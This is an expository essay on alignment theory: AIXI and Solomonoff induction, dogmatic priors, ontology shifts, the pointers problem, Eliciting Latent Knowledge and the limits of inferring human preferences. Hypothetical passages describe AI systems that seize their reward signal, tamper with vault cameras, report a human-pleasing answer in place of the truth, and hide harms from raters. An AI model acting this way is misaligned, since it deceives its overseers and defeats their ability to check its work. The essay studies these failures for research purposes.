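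The weights affect how much the predictor loses before it learns, and they depend on the universal machine. A programmer can design a machine on which "print 1100 over and over" is a very short program. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of each program. That number depends only on the two machines, but it has no upper limit. In the example, a machine that swapped the lengths of the 8-bit and 12-bit programs would have given the next 1 a probability of 1/17 instead of 16/17. More data would correct a poor choice here, but unlimited computing power alone wouldn't show which machine to start with.

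### Low-level physics models

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) pairs Solomonoff induction with a more concrete ideal, Bayesian updating on low-level physics models. A hypothesis might give the position and motion of every molecule in some region at a starting time, along with the laws that govern what happens next. The computer runs each hypothesis forward to work out what the available sensors would have recorded. It then updates on the real recordings and averages over the hypotheses to predict the next recordings.

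People who forecast a forest fire reason about trees, wind and dry ground because they can't follow the molecules. In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth argued that systems with limited information and computation will often learn models with several levels, as people do. With plenty of both, a system predicts better by modelling the lowest level directly, because a summary such as "dry ground" leaves out details that sometimes matter.

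Solomonoff induction needs no knowledge of physics, whereas a physics modeller has to start with a set of possible laws. A modeller who allowed only Newtonian mechanics could never learn quantum mechanics, because no data can raise a prior of zero. Solomonoff's hypotheses include any physics that a program can simulate, which is why Wentworth treated Solomonoff induction as more general. But a program has to output sensor readings as well as simulate a world, so it also needs some bits to specify where in that world the sensor is.

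The two ideals also differ in what a researcher can inspect. Every physics model has a known format, so anyone can look up where it places a given molecule. A program in Solomonoff's mixture can work in any way, provided that it prints the right symbols. But even the physics model has no entry for a tree. *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a simulated forest, which contains all the information about its trees without marking which molecules belong to them. The same is true of simulated people and what they value, since a model can predict perfectly without such labels.

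### From prediction to action

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, combines Solomonoff's predictor with a search over actions. It lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a number rₖ, the reward. In a game of chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The hypotheses are now programs q that take the agent's actions as input and print the observations and rewards that follow. AIXI chooses its action by this formula:

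aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖ rₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘ rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- The last sum gives the weight of one possible history. It includes only programs that would print exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Since the history contains everything that has already happened, refuted programs drop out.
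- The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.
- Each of the other sums averages over what the environment might send next, and each max picks the action with the highest average.
- Arg max returns the action itself instead of its value.

AIXI's procedure is close to Shannon's for chess. Both work backwards from the end, but AIXI averages over the environment's possible replies, whereas Shannon's machine assumes the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the machine. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* also compares AIXI to an idealized chess computer that wins by brute force. AIXI's task is harder because it has to learn the rules as it plays.

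To see how the formula accounts for learning, suppose AIXI can pull a left or a right lever, and only two programs fit its history, one of 8 bits and one of 12. As before, their probabilities are 16/17 and 1/17. The left lever always gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right lever gives a reward of 0 under the 8-bit program and 10 under the 12-bit program.

With one cycle left, AIXI pulls the left lever for a certain reward of 1, because the right lever gives only 10/17 on average. With two cycles left, it tries the right lever. This has a 1/17 chance of yielding 10, in which case AIXI can pull it again for a total of 20. Otherwise AIXI gets nothing, goes back to the left lever and ends with 1. The average is 36/17, or about 2.12, which beats the 2 from pulling the left lever twice. AIXI explores without a separate rule for exploring because its formula includes the value of what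 it might find out.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter stressed that AIXI is completely defined, unlike frameworks that leave gaps to fill later. In a 2009 paper, he had made the stronger claim that the theory solves all the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones. AIXI still has influential supporters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes the theory as a well-understood endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

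However, the definition depends on AIXI being a Cartesian agent, separate from its environment except for its inputs and outputs. A real agent is part of the world it has to learn about, as Soares points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, and that world is larger than the agent.

### The indestructible box

The indestructible box that Soares used for computer vision in MIRI's 2015 post could also produce a conversation and score the replies. He wrote that, roughly speaking, researchers know how to use the same brute-force search, with programs as hypotheses, to solve any problem in which an agent learns from rewards.

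The brute-force program can use the hypotheses even though they are opaque. It feeds each one a series of actions and reads the score, which is output as a separate number, so it never has to find a picture or a conversation inside the hypothesis.

Soares credited this general solution to Hutter and Shane Legg. He added that Google DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start work on artificial general intelligence.

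Unlimited computation doesn't make the box indestructible, so AIXI still has an incentive to seize its reward signal. Nor does it provide the scoring rule. Hutter noted that playing chess perfectly becomes trivial with unlimited computation, but driving a car does not, because the problem is hard to define. The rules of chess determine who has won, but someone would have to decide what counts as good driving before a box could score it.

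### Priors that data never correct

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines AIXI and notes that the definition depends slightly on the choice of universal machine. "Slightly" is fair for prediction, at least in the long run, but greatly understates the effect on action. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the wrong machine can make AIXI behave badly throughout its lifetime.

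One change to the lever example shows how. Suppose that under the 8-bit program, pulling the right lever ends all rewards permanently. With m cycles left, AIXI expects to earn m by always pulling the left lever and 10m/17 by trying the right lever now. The left lever is better for any m, so AIXI never tries the right one. Both programs predict the same reward from the left lever, so the odds between them stay at 16 to 1. If the 12-bit program is the true one, AIXI earns a tenth of what it could have earned, even though it correctly predicts every reward it receives.

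Leike and Hutter's general construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and π is any rule that a program can follow, such as always doing nothing. The construction starts with an ordinary universal prior and adds an imaginary environment that behaves exactly as this prior predicts while the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, the reward in this environment is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The added environment has a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior has a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number.

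As long as the agent obeys, the two parts make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, which are 1/(1+ε) and ε/(1+ε) when scaled to add up to 1. Disobeying gives no reward in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects obeying to give a reward greater than ε, which is close to 0.

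The result is still a universal prior, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight. Yet an agent with such a prior can be worse than useless. Leike and Hutter gave the case of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a rule that gets only every third bit right, when guessing at random would get half. (An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes this, because it has no reason to fear hell.)

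This is consistent with the loss bound. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can learn from every mistake, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but generally not the rewards it would have received by behaving differently.

They also built an indifference prior for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m cycles. It uses a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, and each 1 among them swaps the agent's action in the corresponding cycle. The prior gives every pattern of swaps the same weight, so any series of actions leads to the same expected rewards, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how its designer chose to break ties. This machine is plainly contrived. It has no program of m bits or fewer, and the result fails if the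 agent runs for more cycles than the designer planned.

Nobody has found a satisfactory test for ruling out contrived machines. One proposal requires that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translator, but a dogmatic machine can pass this test. With ε at 1/1000, it needs only about 10 extra bits to run a standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the extra length depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the standard machine and the rule π, and "do nothing" is a short rule. The test also leaves open how to choose the standard machine.

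### Optimal on average

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. This does not guarantee success in its actual environment. In one computable environment, choosing left on the first move brings a reward of 1 forever and choosing right brings 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. A Bayes-optimal agent makes whichever choice its prior favours. If that choice is wrong, the agent receives 0 forever, and neither more data nor more computation can help.

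Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property sounds more objective, but Leike and Hutter showed that every agent has it when the environments include all the computable ones. If a rival beats an agent in some environment, their actions must differ at some point. Some computable environment leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives the agent a reward of 1 forever and the rival a reward of 0 forever. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

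Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a similar problem. It scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the test and the agent use the same universal machine, but with a dogmatic prior it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. On a suitably chosen test, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

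Researchers had also hoped that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this conjecture failed and that added exploration can help. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then updates its probabilities and draws again. Leike proved that the value of such an agent's behavior converges to the best available.

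The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "best available" means the best the agent can still do from its current situation. In the lever example, a Thompson sampler will eventually draw the 12-bit program and pull the right lever. If that program is true, the agent finds a reward of 10 that AIXI would have missed. If the 8-bit program is true, the agent loses all future reward and then counts as optimal, because no action could earn more. Leike and Hutter raised this objection to a related standard of optimality, which an agent can meet by walking into a trap. Leike also bounded the total reward that a Thompson sampler loses through its mistakes, but only for environments where it can recover from them.

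An agent that collects its own data can't find out whether the right-hand lever is a trap without pulling it. It could learn this safely from a record of what happened when someone else pulled it. "Unlimited data" includes such a record if the phrase covers the results of actions that nobody in the agent's position has risked taking, but not if it means only that the agent lives for a very long time.

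## Goals about the world instead of sensor readings

AIXI can pursue a goal only after someone has turned that goal into a reward, and most of what people want doesn't come as a numerical input. Soares used the example of a diamond-making computer to argue that nobody can yet write a program that directly pursues a goal about the world, even if the goal is simple and computing power is unlimited.

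### The Jupiter-sized diamond maker

In MIRI's 2015 post, Soares gave the imaginary computer access to the internet, robotic factories and laboratories. He defined diamond as carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms, and let the machine take anything apart to get the carbon. Soares divided the programmer's job into three steps:

1. Model the world, using observations to build and refine a representation of it.
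2. Predict what would happen under each possible plan.
3. Rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the best plan.

(A real agent would mix these steps, he noted, because it would waste effort by predicting outcomes that were obviously poor.)

Solomonoff's method seems to provide most of this. With programs q weighted as in AIXI's formula, the diamond maker could choose a plan a like this:

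best plan = arg max over a of Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × D(q, a),

where the sum covers the programs that fit the observations so far, and D(q, a) is the amount of diamond in the world that q describes if the agent follows plan a. Everything in the formula has a definition except D. In AIXI's formula the total reward takes the place of D, and AIXI can read it from q's output. The diamond maker's programs print only sensor readings, and the amount of diamond in the universe isn't one of them. The agent would have to look inside q, find whatever represents carbon atoms and covalent bonds, and count.

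Nobody knows how to define D, because q can be any program and D has to work for all of them. Suppose three programs print identical camera images under every plan. The first keeps a table of atoms with their types, positions and bonds. The second stores a compressed quantum state. The third draws a laboratory the way a video game does and computes nothing behind the walls. A programmer with the documentation for the table of atoms could easily write D for it. The same code would return nonsense for the quantum state, and it isn't clear what the right answer would be for the video game. More computing power would let the agent run more programs for longer, but it wouldn't show what the data inside them represents.

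If the agent's hypotheses are low-level physics models in a known format, a programmer can define D as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if every hypothesis is about atoms and bonds, the agent can never discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. So the programmer has to choose between unreadable hypotheses that cover any computable physics and readable ones that cover only the physics someone thought to include.

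Soares wanted models without either fault, and people seem to have something like them. He suggested that we first model the world in terms of things like rocks and people, then learn that these consist of atoms, and later that atoms have parts. We are never certain that the lowest level we know of is the last, and we keep caring about rocks and people throughout. Nobody had turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, even one that relied on brute force.

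A supervisor could instead press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamonds, since programmers can pick out the button's signal by hand. Soares accepted that this was much easier, but objected that a highly intelligent system won't always behave correctly if its only guide is a signal from a much less intelligent supervisor.

Cannell doubted that the example was as simple as it looked. He argued that a diamond is a pattern in someone's mind that depends on that person's model of the world, so a programmer would have to copy a significant part of that model into the machine. He thought a programmer who could do that might as well give the machine a better goal. Soares's definition of diamond, a single line of chemistry, makes Cannell's estimate look too high only because readers already have the concepts of carbon and a covalent bond. The machine's hypotheses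 may not represent either concept in a form that anyone can find.

### Translating a goal into a new model

A programmer might define the agent's goal in a readable model of the world, then translate the goal whenever the agent finds a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to work out such a translation. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including the states and objects that the model recognizes. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which its programmer has defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. Its goal, which was defined in the old model, doesn't assign a value to any state in the new one.

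De Blanc proposed translating each new state into the old model and asking what it would have been worth there. Let U(t) be the value of a state t in the old model, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that a state s in the new model corresponds to t. The value of s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t), summed over all old states t.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc worked with small models that have a finite list of hidden states. Each action has a table giving the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a separate table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. He compared the models only by their behavior, ignoring the names of the states. With a good translation, either model can stand in for the other. For example, translating a state from the new model into the old one, taking an action there and translating the result back should give probabilities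 close to those the new model predicts. The sensor readings should match too. De Blanc added up the mismatches in both directions, measuring each by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and had a computer search for the translation with the smallest total.

He tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal was to stand at the right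 end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The test was easy in one respect, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. A goal stated as a sensor reading would have worked in the longer corridor without translation. Suppose the goal had instead been to stand in the third of the four cells, which looks the same as the second. De Blanc's φ gives the fourth of the five cells a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. If the programmer had meant "two steps from the left end", this would be the wrong cell. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, and neither model includes which one the programmer meant.

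De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it wasn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. Unbounded analysis sets the second complaint aside, but the method would still have trouble with Soares's unreadable programs. A program with limited memory fits de Blanc's format, since its hidden states are the possible contents of its memory. However, his total gives every state equal weight, and a running program never reaches most of those states, so the search would mostly be matching states that never occur. Giving more weight to the states that do occur could fix that, but the ambiguity in the corridor would remain.

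### Values defined inside a person's model

Diamond has a chemical definition. Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are harder to locate because they concern things in people's own models of the world. He represented a person as an ideal Bayesian agent. Some variables in the agent's model are observations, such as the light that reaches its eyes. Most are latent variables, such as trees, friends and other people's happiness, which the agent infers from its observations. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and its utility depends mainly on the latent variables.

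People care about what is true as well as what they believe. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even with no prospect of finding out. An AI that forged a convincing letter from the friend would make the person more confident that the friend is happy, but it wouldn't fulfill the wish. So the inputs to people's values aren't their estimates of the world. Complete physical descriptions of the world don't seem to be the inputs either, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth's most awkward case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do.

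The AI also has to predict the effects of its actions. If it uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses a perfect physics model, it predicts well, but that model may not contain a variable for "friend", in which case the person's utility function lacks an input it needs. Wentworth's pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world, or in another model, to correspond to a given latent variable, and to find what does, if anything.

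He considered two ways around this. An AI could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask which they prefer. People would rank a world low if the pictures included news reports of mass graves, but they wouldn't notice a massacre that never made the news, so the AI might learn to hide massacres. Or the AI could describe its possible actions and have people rank those. People would then need enough computing power to foresee the consequences, an accurate model of the world, and a place in that model for each action. Unlimited computation supplies only the first. Someone who lived before modern biology, and whose model had no place for genes, couldn't rank a plan that involved genetic engineering, however long they thought about it. Watching what people do isn't enough either, since their behaviour depends on their estimates.

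Wentworth thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but he didn't think it was hopeless. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. An alien with a completely different model of the world could recognize the pattern, because the pattern is useful for prediction. Trees may therefore have a counterpart in an AI's model even though ghosts don't. Somebody would still have to find that counterpart and connect the AI's goal to it.

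### Asking the predictor

One way to find it would be to train the AI to answer questions about what its model represents. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this approach at the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best.

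Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the video after tampering presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The researchers wanted to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where people can tell from the video what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

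Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. They assumed the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how the variables depend on one another. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator scans the points, finds the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and answers with that.

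In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If the people labeling the data sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. In hard cases the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Harder training data would not separate the translator from a simulator that could do perfect inference in the person's network. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. The camera software might have a hundred flaws that a person could think of. If the operator exploits the ninth and an observer checks only the twelfth, seventeenth and ninetieth, the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would then give wrong answers during training. But a simulator with perfect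 inference would check all hundred flaws and find the ninth, just as the translator does. It would fail only when an attack depended on something missing from the person's network altogether, such as an unfamiliar physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. No human operator would think of that attack, so it would never appear in the training data.

Perfect inference isn't computationally feasible, so the researchers assumed that the simulator does the best inference it can. That would be enough if the simulator missed an attack only when the predictor missed it too. With more computation, the simulator imitates an honest reporter more closely, but it still isn't honest.

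They also considered using AI assistants to speed up science until human knowledge covered everything in the predictor's network. The objection was that honest reporting had to take only a little more computation than training the predictor, and teaching people everything it had learned might take far more. Unlimited computation removes this objection but leaves another problem, which they called ontology mismatch. Even the best possible network might have no variables for diamonds or robbers. People studying it would be like someone who receives the source code of a simulated universe and has to find the people in it. The researchers suspected that the right correspondence would be obvious once somebody found it, but they wanted a procedure for recognizing it that would work for any network, even if nobody had time to carry it out. Such a procedure would be an unbounded solution, and they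 didn't have one.

Another approach accepts that both reporters fit the training data and penalizes the simulator for how it works. The simulator needs an entire model of a person, whereas the translator needs only definitions of the person's concepts in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the definitions get longer as the predictor's model moves from everyday objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the model of the person stays the same size. The researchers found a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to make its own. This helps only if the training cases require inferences that are hard for the simulator and that the translator gets right. A case that depends on decoding an encrypted message might not help, because both reporters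 could fail at it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, the simulator answers "yes" in both cases, while the translator answers "yes" when the diamond is there and "no" when it is missing. The counterexample was a reporter that varies its answers by randomizing its behaviour. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center used the same example of a vault with cameras and looked for another way to tell whether the diamond stays or only appears to.

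Researchers constructed these failures on paper as counterexamples, so they show that a training method could go wrong but not how often it would. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of solving the problem in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He and his colleagues thought that a clean mismatch of physics, in which people think about solid objects and the AI models atoms, was a useful picture but not very likely in practice. They were more worried about predictors whose inner workings didn't match anything people would recognize as a concept.

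### Two formal approaches

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also replaces AIXI's total reward with a utility function u that gives a value to each complete history of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected u. The paper proves that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous, which means roughly that what happens late enough barely affects u. To show why a condition like this is needed, it gives the example of an agent that gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best.

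Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to value a history that stops, because some of AIXI's hypotheses make predictions for a while and then print nothing more. They compared two interpretations. In one, the agent has died. In the other, the hypothesis leaves the rest unknown, and they assumed the worst continuation. The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by one half at the first step, and the weight halves at each later step. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3 if the end of the history means death. If it means ignorance, the value is 4/3, because the worst continuation still gives 1, the smallest possible reward, at every step.

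This covers many more goals than reward does, but u still depends only on what the agent does and observes. If a real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same history, u gives them the same value. A programmer could define u as the expected amount of diamond given the history, but calculating that expectation requires D, the function missing from Soares's program.

In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions under which a latent variable in one agent's model must be a function of the latent variables in another's. They call variables that meet these conditions *natural latents*. The result assumes that both agents make the same predictions about some shared observations, though their models may explain them differently.

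A lump of crystal illustrates the exact version. Suppose we divide the observations into readings from the left half and readings from the right half. A person's model has a variable for whether the lump is diamond or graphite, and the readings from either half are enough to determine it. An AI's model has a variable Λ, which can be anything that accounts for everything the two halves have in common, so that once Λ is known, the readings from one half give no further information about the other. Λ therefore determines whether the lump is diamond.

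To see why, suppose instead that for some value of Λ the lump had a 30% chance of being diamond. The two halves are independent given Λ, so the left half would look like diamond and the right half like graphite with a probability of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. But the halves always agree, so the probability of diamond must be 0% or 100% for every value of Λ. Anyone who knows Λ can therefore work out whether the lump is diamond. Wentworth and Lorell also proved approximate versions of this result for cases where the conditions nearly hold.

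This gives some support to Wentworth's hope about trees, since it explains why very different modellers might share a concept that shows up in many places. But it guarantees only that a translation exists, which could be very complicated. The conditions also exclude the case that worried Christiano and colleagues, because no part of the footage from a tampered camera shows whether the diamond is still in the vault, whereas either half of the crystal is enough to identify the lump.

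### Whether one true model is the mistake

Kaj Sotala, a commenter on MIRI's 2015 post, suspected that the whole question came from thinking of intelligence as something like AIXI. An agent with infinite computing power can use a single model of the world and derive every prediction from its lowest level. It then makes sense to ask what the agent should do when carbon atoms turn out not to be part of that level. No real system has enough computing power to work this way. It would instead keep several models and switch between them, using a detailed one only when the extra precision was worth the computing time. It would also build its detailed models to serve goals it already had at a higher level, so it would focus on the details that mattered for those goals. For such a system, Sotala argued, it isn't coherent to ask what happens when the one true model loses its carbon atoms.

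If he is right, the idealization itself creates the problem of changing ontologies. His account fits how people behave. Chemists didn't stop caring about diamonds when physicists discovered quantum mechanics, and they didn't have to search a wavefunction for carbon, because they kept their old concepts and connected the new theory to them. De Blanc's agent has an ontological crisis only because it discards its old model.

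But Soares wanted an algorithm that builds models with many levels, rather than a single low-level model, and keeps pursuing the same goal as levels are added. This is close to what Sotala described. Sotala replaced the question with how to ensure that an AI maps the right arrangement of subatomic objects to its concept of carbon, and that its utility function keeps using that concept whichever model the AI is working with. Someone with unlimited computing power could run such a system too, but nobody knows how to write it, so the relaxed problem has no known solution on Sotala's description either.

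The vault example is further evidence that the difficulty is not entirely an artefact of assuming unlimited data and computation. Christiano and colleagues assumed an ordinary learned predictor and limited computation, and they still couldn't find a training method that was sure to produce the translator. The idealization adds the special case in which familiar objects are missing from the AI's model because it represents everything as particles or fields, and they considered that case unlikely.

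Sotala also predicted that AI researchers would solve his version of the question in the course of their normal work, whether or not they cared about safety, because he thought that any general AI would need a solution and that experimental machine learning was the best way to find one. This is plausible for the part about models. A system that can't connect its model of chemistry to its model of physics will make bad predictions, so developers have every reason to fix it, and experiments can test how well language models have learned human concepts. The prediction is less plausible for the part about goals. A developer who scores a system on what the camera shows will see the same results whether the system is aiming at the diamond or at the picture of it, until the picture no longer matches the diamond.

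## Inferring what a person wants from complete knowledge of their behaviour

Nobody can write down the goal of an AI that is supposed to help people in general, as Soares could for the diamond maker. The AI would have to find out what people want, and the obvious evidence is what they say and do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward from someone's behaviour so that a machine can pursue the same reward.

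### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano's easy goal inference problem removes the practical obstacles to this approach by giving the researcher unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano considered the problem wide open and thought it would still be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

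He assumed both the computing power and the table because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply something like them. AI developers will probably learn to predict people well and match expert performance anyway. He took prediction for granted to isolate what alignment requires beyond the knowledge needed to build AI.

A complete table of a person's behaviour contains their answer to every question anyone could ask, in every wording, including the answers they would give after a year of reflection. A researcher therefore can't get new evidence by interviewing the person, because the table already contains whatever they would say.

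Suppose a table lists what a person would do in every situation. The person plays chess badly, and the table shows that in a certain position they would move a knight and lose their queen. A machine that models them perfectly will lose the queen too. To play better on their behalf, it has to treat the knight move as a mistake and winning as the goal. But perhaps the opponent is the player's young daughter and the player meant to lose. A more accurate model can't show whether the move was a mistake, because every entry in the table is already correct.

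This is why Christiano thought the usual standard in machine learning, that more accurate models are better, leads only to imitation. To do better than the person, a machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep. Existing models of mistakes were very simple, and many assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions.

Simple models can be good enough in narrow domains. Christiano's example was driving from one place to another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He didn't expect listing the ways people depart from rationality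 to be any easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain is optimizing might well be "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone is looking for.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, turned this difficulty into theorems. They described a person with three mathematical objects:

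- The policy π gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- The reward R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
- The planner p turns a reward into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations.

A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The AI knows exactly what π is and how the world responds to each action, so it has nothing more to learn from watching the person.

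Their basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner ignores the reward it is given and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

A single choice shows the problem. Maya can take a slice of cake or an apple, and she takes the cake. All four of these pairs predict this choice.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for apple | What a helper maximizing this reward would give her |
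|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Apple |
| Indifferent: takes the cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Impulsive: takes whatever is sweetest | 0 | 1 | Apple |

A friend who knows that Maya is trying to eat less sugar might favour the impulsive pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three pairs degenerate and can build them for any policy. When extended from one choice to a whole life, the greedy pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do in each situation and 0 for everything else. An AI that adopted this reward would imitate the person, as Christiano warned. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward, so an AI that adopted its reward would do anything except what the person would do.

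Offering Maya more choices doesn't help, since each degenerate pair already covers every situation in the table.

The possible cost of choosing the wrong reward is large. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Let G be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward. Then every policy has a regret of at least G/2 under some reward:

1. Take the reward R with the widest gap between the totals that the best and worst policies earn. That gap is G.
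2. The AI's policy earns a total somewhere in the gap. If the total is in the lower half, the policy falls at least G/2 short of the best policy for R.
3. If it is in the upper half, switch to −R, which reverses the ranking of all policies. The AI's policy now falls at least G/2 short of the best policy for −R.

Both R and −R fit whatever the person did, so the AI can't guarantee a better result after studying the whole table than before. Suppose Maya's reward is 1 for one food and −1 for the other, which makes G equal to 2. A helper that gives her cake risks a regret of 2. A helper that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever food she wants, and no helper can guarantee a lower average. Mindermann and Armstrong credit this bound to Tom Everitt and colleagues in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the conference version of the same paper.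 Everitt and colleagues had proved it for agents with a corrupted reward signal.

The bound concerns only the worst case and treats all rewards alike, however implausible. Hardly anyone believes that Maya hates cake and always chooses what she hates. A prior could reflect this by giving the anti-greedy pair a low probability. But all the pairs that fit her behaviour predict it equally well, so observing it doesn't change their relative odds from those in the prior, as with the hidden man and the imperfect chess machine.

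### Why simplicity doesn't single out the right pair

The obvious candidate is a prior that favours simple explanations, like the one in Solomonoff induction. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program) and argued as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the person's policy, and this takes only one short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
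2. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the indifferent pair needs only "do this whatever the reward is" and a reward of 0.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit.

Negating both the planner and the reward in the true pair, if there is one, also gives a pair that fits the behaviour equally well, has the opposite reward and is about equally complex. Searching for the highest reward takes about as much code as searching for the lowest, so a simplicity prior gives little reason to prefer what a person wants over its exact opposite.

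This part of the argument is only semi-formal because it relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann defined as one in which these conversions add at most c bits, where c is a number that seems intuitively low enough. Without this condition the claim can fail, since someone could design a language that encodes the true pair as a single 0 and gives every other pair an enormously long encoding.

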